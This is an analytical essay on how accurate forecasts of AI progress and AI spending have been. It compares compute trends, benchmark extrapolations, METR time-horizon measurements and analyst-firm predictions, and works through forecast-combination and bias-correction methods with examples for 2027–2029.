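Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, did much better in February 2022 with data from a longer period. They estimated a doubling time of about six months. Starting from GPT-3, that implies growth of about 51 times by GPT-4 in March 2023 and 1,290 times by xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI later estimated the computing power behind both models, and its figures imply growth of about 67 and 1,600 times. The log errors are

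ln(51/67) = −0.27 and ln(1,290/1,600) = −0.22

An error of about 20% over five years would be excellent for a market-size forecast. But developers don't publish these figures, so the outcomes are also estimates. Starting from a larger 2021 model would more than double the second error.

Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) estimated that, if scores kept rising with model size as they had so far, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to score 40% on the MATH benchmark, and called that size impractical. Google's Minerva passed 50% the following year with 540 billion parameters. Google had trained it on mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning, and a projection based on size alone doesn't account for either change.

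David Owen of Epoch AI found in 2024 that extrapolating across a tenfold increase in training compute predicted a combined score on a set of difficult tasks with an average error of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 points for individual tasks. A forecast of AI's general level is therefore more trustworthy than a forecast that it will pass a particular exam.

Progress can change speed even on general measures. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It did not speed up on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

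One such general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a still-active comment thread, points out that the best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's models caused that change, and Anthropic's did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated the recent speed-up at Anthropic to be about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Extrapolating from 2025 would have been fairly safe for the industry's best score but would have produced forecasts that were too low for Anthropic's own scores.

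### How long a task AI can finish

METR also publishes the most widely quoted trend in AI capability. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, and then has the model try each one several times. It fits a curve of the form

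chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It said they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of roughly an hour. The table extends both rates from there, using four months for the faster one, and compares the projections with the next year's measurements.

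| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |

The main trend was too low by a factor of almost four after a year, a log error of −1.35. The faster trend was nearly perfect in November and 40% too low in February. METR's update at the start of 2026 moved towards the faster rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

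*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the February measurement. The interval is very wide because few of METR's tasks are that long. But the seven-month trend implied 3.1 hours, which is below even the bottom of that interval. The model also succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, with a middle 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it, so her expert judgement had improved on the trend, but apparently by far too little.

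A few months earlier, moving further from the trend would have been a mistake. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes arguments for very fast progress that had seemed good. Such progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The doubling time had fallen from 210 days historically to about 135, which was nowhere near enough to reach eight hours.

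It may be impossible to score Cotra's forecast properly. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A trend becomes less useful if researchers have to replace the test just as forecasts based on the old one come due. Market forecasts have a similar problem when a firm redefines the market.

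Critics have also questioned whether equal steps in time horizon mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of the easier range in 2023 and 2024. Part of the speed-up that METR saw in 2024 may therefore come from its choice of tasks, though that can't explain the rise from 5 hours to 12.

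Errors in the human times matter less than they might seem to. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that they could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months:

4 × log₂(2.3) = 4.8

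A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI's use in their own research (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap shows how much someone could overestimate AI by reading a horizon of 100 hours as the ability to do two and a half weeks of an employee's job. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the companies' tasks and methods differ from METR's.

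### The break in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published for METR two days later, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Extending the first line from February to November would have predicted a fall of about 0.017, but the second line gives 0.117.

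Extrapolation would have missed this break, though the factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that it ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI tested on only a small set of its own code, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

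Someone who knew OpenAI might have seen the break in the trend coming. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the earlier slow trend reflected a temporary failure at one company, and OpenAI's own staff were best placed to know that.

It's also unclear how much the break reflects a change in capability. Techkoll reports that ECI and a similar index from METR show no break at that time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models went from struggling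 with school mathematics to winning Olympiad gold, so a forecaster who relied on loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch in 2026 is that models also differ in how well they use long answers, a skill that raises scores on the capability indices but that loss doesn't measure.

### Studies that compare methods

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the largest comparison of surveys and trends here, though it isn't about AI. Mullins checked forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, on topics including technology, population, energy and the economy. A forecast succeeded if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Removing 12 extreme misses left 423 forecasts.

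| Method | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess | n/a | 21% |

Forecasts based on quantitative trends beat expert opinion by a margin that would very rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0001). That calculation assumes the forecasts are independent, but all except one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. The trend forecasts came from three documents, and half of their successes came from one NASA study of space. Without that study, 19 of the 50 remaining trend forecasts succeeded, or 38%, the same rate as for models. The comparison may therefore reflect the quality of a few documents as much as the quality of the methods.

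Mullins also concludes that every method beats a random guess, but her figures don't support this for expert opinion. The experts scored 17%, slightly below the 21% for a random guess. Her test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, so its failure to show this for the experts isn't evidence that they were better. Open Philanthropy later called the study's results "difficult to learn from".

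The expert forecasts do resemble the record on AI in one way. Among the 19 whose events happened, the events came an average of 6.3 years earlier than predicted, compared with 0.6 years later for forecasts of quantitative trends. But the experts' average excludes predicted events that never happened, and Mullins's researchers judged that some of the predicted inventions already existed when the RAND report came out.

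The study applies only loosely to AI. Population changes smoothly because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born, and nothing similar holds for the score of next year's language model. RAND's panel also had far less data than AI researchers have today. The result mildly supports starting from a measured trend when a long one exists.

Meng and colleagues (2021) made a closer comparison by testing experts and statistical models on the same quantities. They took experts' earlier forecasts of what energy technologies would cost in 2019, produced forecasts for the same year with models based on past costs, and compared both with the actual costs. The models were more accurate, but both methods underestimated how far costs would fall for most technologies. Like AI, solar panels and batteries have improved quickly for years, but their costs have been recorded for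 decades in a clear unit. METR's series starts in 2019, and its tasks are already too easy to measure the newest AI models well.

### Different questions, different errors

None of these studies compares analyst firms with surveys or trends on the same AI questions. The closest match is on artificial general intelligence, which Gartner's 2024 chart put more than ten years away. AI Impacts' respondents, using a different definition, gave it a 50% chance by 2047. The two forecasts could both be right, since Gartner's is about adoption and the survey's is about capability, and the dates for both are still in the future.

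Raw errors from the separate records don't settle which method is best, because some quantities grow much faster than others. Most forecasters were only 12% too low about chip sales in 2021, but sales grew by just 26% that year, while METR's time horizon grew about twelvefold in one. A fairer measure is the share of the growth that each forecast captured:

share = ln(forecast growth) / ln(actual growth)

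A forecast of no change scores zero and a perfect one scores 100%.

| Forecast | Growth forecast | Actual growth | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending in 2026: Gartner, October 2025 | 1.19× | 1.63× | 36% |
| Data-centre spending in 2026: same growth as in 2025 | 1.47× | 1.63× | 79% |
| METR's time horizon, a year ahead: seven-month doubling | 3.1× | 12× | 45% |
| METR's time horizon, a year ahead: four-month doubling | 7.2× | 12× | 79% |
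| MATH, a year ahead: Hypermind forecasters | 1.8× | 7.3× | 31% |

The actual figure for data centres is Gartner's July estimate for 2026. By this measure, Gartner did about as well as the Hypermind forecasters and somewhat worse than METR's main trend. Extending the most recent growth rate did best for both spending and time horizons. However, the forecasts cover three different questions (spending, time horizons and MATH scores), and all five come from periods of unusually fast growth, when extending the recent rate tends to do well.

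Forecasts from analysts, researchers, superforecasters and simple trend extrapolation have all been too low for some part of the AI boom. This makes it hard to blame any one group's errors on its incentives or methods. Agreement between an analyst's forecast and a survey also isn't much reassurance, because both may have missed the same thing.

A direct test would be inexpensive. Each October, someone could ask a panel of researchers and a group of superforecasters the same questions Gartner answers about next year's data-centre spending and use of AI agents, before they see Gartner's answers. The test could also include a forecast that simply repeats the past year's growth. Five or six years of results, including at least one bad year for the industry, would be better evidence of the firms' relative accuracy than the separate track records.

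## How much weight to give an analyst forecast

Nobody has run such a test, so readers have to base the weight on the existing record. That means identifying which quantity the analyst predicted, correcting for any known bias, estimating how far off the forecast is likely to be, and combining it with other forecasts of the same quantity.

Checking what a forecast measures is sometimes enough to rule it out. In May 2026 Gartner said that vendors and the largest cloud companies dominated its forecast of AI spending, while other businesses had yet to use their spending power. Total spending could grow quickly even if few new businesses adopted AI, so the forecast deserves almost no weight in predicting adoption.

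### Correcting for bias

To correct for bias, a reader can average the log errors of past forecasts made equally far ahead and subtract the average from the logarithm of the new forecast. The five pre-boom market forecasts made two to seven years ahead, from smartphones to virtual reality, had an average log error of +0.88. Taken at face value, this means dividing every such forecast by

e^0.88 = 2.4

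But the average depends heavily on the virtual reality forecast. Without that forecast, the divisor would be 1.6. The standard error of the average, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is 0.49.

With so few cases, it's safer to apply only part of the correction:

share applied = b² / (b² + s²)

Here s is the standard error and b is how much bias typically varies from one forecaster to another. Nobody has measured b for analyst firms. If it is 0.3, the share is

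0.3² / (0.3² + 0.49²) = 0.27

and the correction shrinks from 0.88 to 0.24, which means dividing the forecast by about 1.3.

Short forecasts need even less correction. The six pre-boom forecasts made up to a year ahead, together with Gartner's October 2025 forecast of data-centre spending, have an average log error of −0.07 with a standard error of 0.08, so the bias could easily be chance.

Correcting for a small bias can make forecasts worse. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, studied four leading forecasters of American economic output, three of them commercial. They calculated 32 average errors, for two measures of output and four forecast horizons, and none differed from zero at the 5% significance level. When they corrected for these errors anyway, their combined forecasts got slightly worse.

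### Combining an analyst's forecast with a trend

Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 how to weight two forecasts of the same quantity. *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), a reprint of their paper, reports that combining two sets of airline passenger forecasts could give a lower mean squared error than either set alone. If neither forecast is biased, the analyst's best weight is

w = (t² − r·a·t) / (a² + t² − 2·r·a·t)

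where a is the spread (standard deviation) of the analyst's errors, t is the spread of the trend's errors, and r is the correlation between them. The trend gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

Suppose that a is 0.5 and t is 0.3, measured in logarithms. The analyst is then typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6 and the trend by a factor of about 1.3. These values are illustrative. If r is 0.3, the analyst's weight is

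(0.09 − 0.045) / (0.25 + 0.09 − 0.09) = 0.18

If the analyst forecasts a market of $300 billion and the trend implies $200 billion, the combined forecast is

200 × (300/200)^0.18 = $215 billion

The spread of the combined forecast's errors is 0.286, about 5% less than the trend's. The analyst has helped, but not much.

If the correlation r between the two forecasts' errors is 0.6, the analyst's forecast should get no weight. Its error then behaves like the trend's whole error plus some unrelated error, so moving towards the analyst would add new error without removing any of the trend's. An analyst who has seen vendors' order books may know something that the trend leaves out, which would lower the correlation. The analyst's forecast can then deserve some weight even though it is less accurate overall.

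More generally, *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that both forecasts get a positive weight only if r is below the smaller spread divided by the larger, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Above that, the less accurate forecast gets a negative weight. At r = 0.8 the analyst's weight would be −30%, so an analyst forecast above the trend would be a reason to forecast below the trend. Few people should trust an estimate of r enough to use a negative weight.

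### Weights from a handful of cases

Nobody knows a, t and r for analysts' AI forecasts. If a reader has five past pairs of forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from −0.79 to 0.93. Even if the spreads of 0.5 and 0.3 were exactly right, the best weight for the analyst's forecast could be anywhere from 36% to −81%.

Weighting forecasts by their past errors can give worse results than a simple average. Clemen and Winkler compared a simple average of the four economic forecasts with a combination whose weights came from the forecasters' previous 20 errors. The simple average's mean squared error was 17.6% lower, on average. When they used only five past errors to set the weights, some results were absurd. In one quarter, the four growth forecasts ranged from 3.3% to 8.5% and actual growth was 6.8%, but the weighted combination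 predicted −9.0%.

Weighting each forecaster only by past accuracy, and ignoring the correlations between forecasters' errors, worked almost as well as the simple average. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) found that other studies also supported ignoring correlations. Simple averages have also done well more recently. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data in M4, a large forecasting competition.

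Claeskens and colleagues explain why a weighted combination of forecasts is not guaranteed to beat a simple average, or even the individual forecasts. The proof that a combination with the best weights beats each forecast on its own assumes those weights are known. In practice, people estimate them from past errors, and mistakes in the weights add to the error of the combined forecast.

Some evidence favours more complicated weights. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, found that few methods beat the simple average for economic growth and unemployment in Europe, but the evidence of gains was stronger for inflation. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that optimal weights become competitive again after a correction for errors that persist from one period to the next, but this correction needs a long series of past errors, which nobody has for AI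 markets. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that variability in the underlying forecasts can hide even large differences between sets of weights, so a failure to beat the simple average doesn't prove that the weights were no better.

Simple averages work best when the forecasters are about equally good. Clemen and Winkler recommend them for forecasters in the same "league", and Wang and colleagues warn that adding inaccurate forecasts can make a combination worse. If the analyst's spread is 0.5, the trend's is 0.3, and the correlation between them is 0.3, a simple average has a spread of 0.33, which is worse than the trend alone. The average would beat the trend only if the analyst's spread were below about 0.44.

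The formula is therefore a rough guide for a reader with only a few past cases. Equal weights are reasonable if there is no good evidence that one forecast is much worse. If the analyst's forecast is clearly worse, choosing between a weight of a quarter and zero is probably about as precise as the evidence allows.

### When several firms agree

Five analyst firms that publish similar forecasts may look like five pieces of evidence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with related errors are worth a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of firms has the same error correlation ρ, then J firms are worth

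J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent firms, according to Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. For five firms with a correlation of 0.8, that is

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.19

With the same correlation, even a hundred firms would be worth less than 1.25 independent ones. If each firm's forecast has an error spread of 0.5, the average of five has a spread of 0.46, compared with 0.22 if they were independent.

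The assumed value of 0.8 isn't extreme. The four economic forecasters Clemen and Winkler studied had error correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. Broomell and Budescu note that experts often have similar training and work from the same information. Analyst firms also talk to many of the same buyers and vendors and can read one another's press releases.

Forecasts of AI spending have moved together. 赵's *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* reports Goldman Sachs's finding that the consensus forecast for five cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 2027 had risen by 66% since the start of 2026, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 spending growth for nine such companies from 50% to 60%. Gartner was also raising its forecasts. These forecasters were all reacting to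 the same companies' plans, so if those companies cut their budgets, the forecasts will probably all be too high.

One sensible approach is to average the analyst firms' forecasts first and then combine that average with the trend. Averaging five firms and one trend as six equal forecasts would give the firms five sixths of the weight, even though together they might provide little more evidence than one firm.

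### Hype-cycle placements as evidence

A placement doesn't give a number to average, but it can change the probability of a statement such as "this technology will become mainstream". The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often technologies that become mainstream get the placement, divided by how often other technologies do. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

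where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 60% of technologies that become mainstream pass through a given placement and 50% of the others do. The likelihood ratio is 1.2. Someone who started at 50%, or odds of 1, now has odds of 1.2, and the new probability is

1.2 / (1 + 1.2) = 55%

Nobody has measured these likelihood ratios for Gartner's charts, but The Economist's rough estimate that four in ten technologies recover from the trough suggests that the ratio for the trough is modest. If 36% of all technologies on the charts become mainstream, then learning that one is in the trough raises its chance to 40%, a ratio of about 1.2. If the overall share is 40%, the ratio is 1 and the placement adds no information. If the share is 50%, the ratio is about 0.7, and learning that a technology is in the trough lowers its chance.

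Repeated placements add less evidence than they seem to. Gartner put AI agents at the peak in both 2025 and 2026, but the same analysts probably relied on much of the same evidence both times, so multiplying two likelihood ratios of 1.2 would overstate their combined weight.

How much weight to give an analyst forecast also depends on the particular statement. In January 2026 Gartner said that AI would be in the "trough of disillusionment" throughout the year, and in the same release it forecast 44% growth in AI spending. Since Gartner expected spending to grow during the trough, readers shouldn't take the trough as evidence that spending will stall.

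### Three forecasts

The table gives the inputs for three forecasts: total AI spending in 2027, the share of organisations with AI agents in late 2029, and the date when AI will be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert a month. The last forecast uses METR's time horizon as its measure, with a month equal to 167 working hours.

| Question | Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
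| AI spending in 2027 | Gartner's forecast | $4.05 trillion | Published forecast |
| | Same growth as in 2026 | $4.19 trillion | Calculated from Gartner's estimates |
| | Gartner's error spread | 0.25 | Assumed; seven short forecasts gave 0.21 |
| | Trend's error spread | 0.35 | Assumed |
| | Error correlation | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Organisations with AI agents in late 2029 | Share in 2026 | 17% | Measured by survey |
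| | Share expecting to deploy them within two years | 60% | Measured by survey, but only as a plan |
| | Delay in those plans | 1 year | Assumed |
| | Growth in the odds of adoption | 1.48 times a year | Assumed |
| | Weight on each forecast | 50% | Assumed |
| Time horizon of 167 hours | Horizon in February 2026 | 12 hours | Measured, with a range of 5.3 to 66 |
| | Doubling time | 4 months | Based on recent measurements; assumed to continue |
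| | Weight on analyst firms | 0 | Judgement |

**AI spending in 2027.** In November Gartner forecast that AI spending would grow 47.5% in 2027, while continuing the 2026 trend would mean growth of about 53%. The trend gets a wider spread because it will fail badly in the year the boom ends, whereas an analyst may hear about cancelled orders beforehand. With the values in the table, the formula gives Gartner a weight of 81%, and the combined forecast is $4.08 trillion. Equal weights would give $4.12 trillion.

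The choice of weight hardly matters here because the two forecasts are so close. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since both start from Gartner's estimate for 2026. The likely error matters much more, because the combined forecast has a spread of 0.24, which gives an 80% range of about $3.0 trillion to $5.6 trillion. That range applies only if Gartner keeps the same definition of AI spending. When Gartner widened that definition in January 2026, its figure for 2024 rose by 16%, which is as large as a typical one-year forecast error.

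**Organisations with AI agents in late 2029.** Companies often carry out their plans late, so the table uses the 60% who expect to deploy agents within two years as a forecast for three years ahead. The other forecast starts from the 17% that already have agents and assumes that adoption follows an S-curve, taking four years to rise from 5% to 20%. On that curve, the odds of adoption grow 1.48-fold a year, and the share reaches 40% in three years. Neither method has a track record, so equal weights are the natural choice, and they give 50%. If each forecast's odds are typically wrong by a factor of 2.2 and the errors have a correlation of 0.3, an 80% range is 30% to 70%.

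Agents' placement at the peak changes the forecast very little. If the central forecast is that 50% of organisations will have agents by then, there is an even chance that the actual share will be higher. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise that chance to 55%, or lower it to 45% if being at the peak is a bad sign for adoption.

A different measure of adoption would change the answer far more. In survey data reported by 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, 12.6% of people used AI every day in mid-2026, only two percentage points more than a year earlier. If the odds of daily use keep growing at the same rate, the share will reach about 21% by mid-2029. Half of organisations could therefore have an agent somewhere while most people still don't use AI every day.

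**A time horizon of one month.** Analyst firms don't forecast this, so it depends on trends and experts. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings:

log₂(167/12) × 4 months = 15 months

That gives May 2027. METR's older doubling time of seven months gives spring 2028. In March, Ajeya Cotra expected the horizon to pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. If it then doubles every four months, the date would be no later than about March 2027. Her view and the trend rely on many of the same measurements, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent forecasts.

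The starting point is also very uncertain. If the horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the four-month trend reaches the 167-hour milestone in October 2027. If it was 66 hours, the trend reached that milestone in July 2026.

Gartner's unchanged estimate that artificial general intelligence is more than 10 years away should barely affect this date, because the firm would probably have published it whether or not this milestone was close. A sharp cut in AI server forecasts could affect the date indirectly. If it led a reader to raise their estimate of the doubling time from four months to six, the date would move from May 2027 to January 2028.
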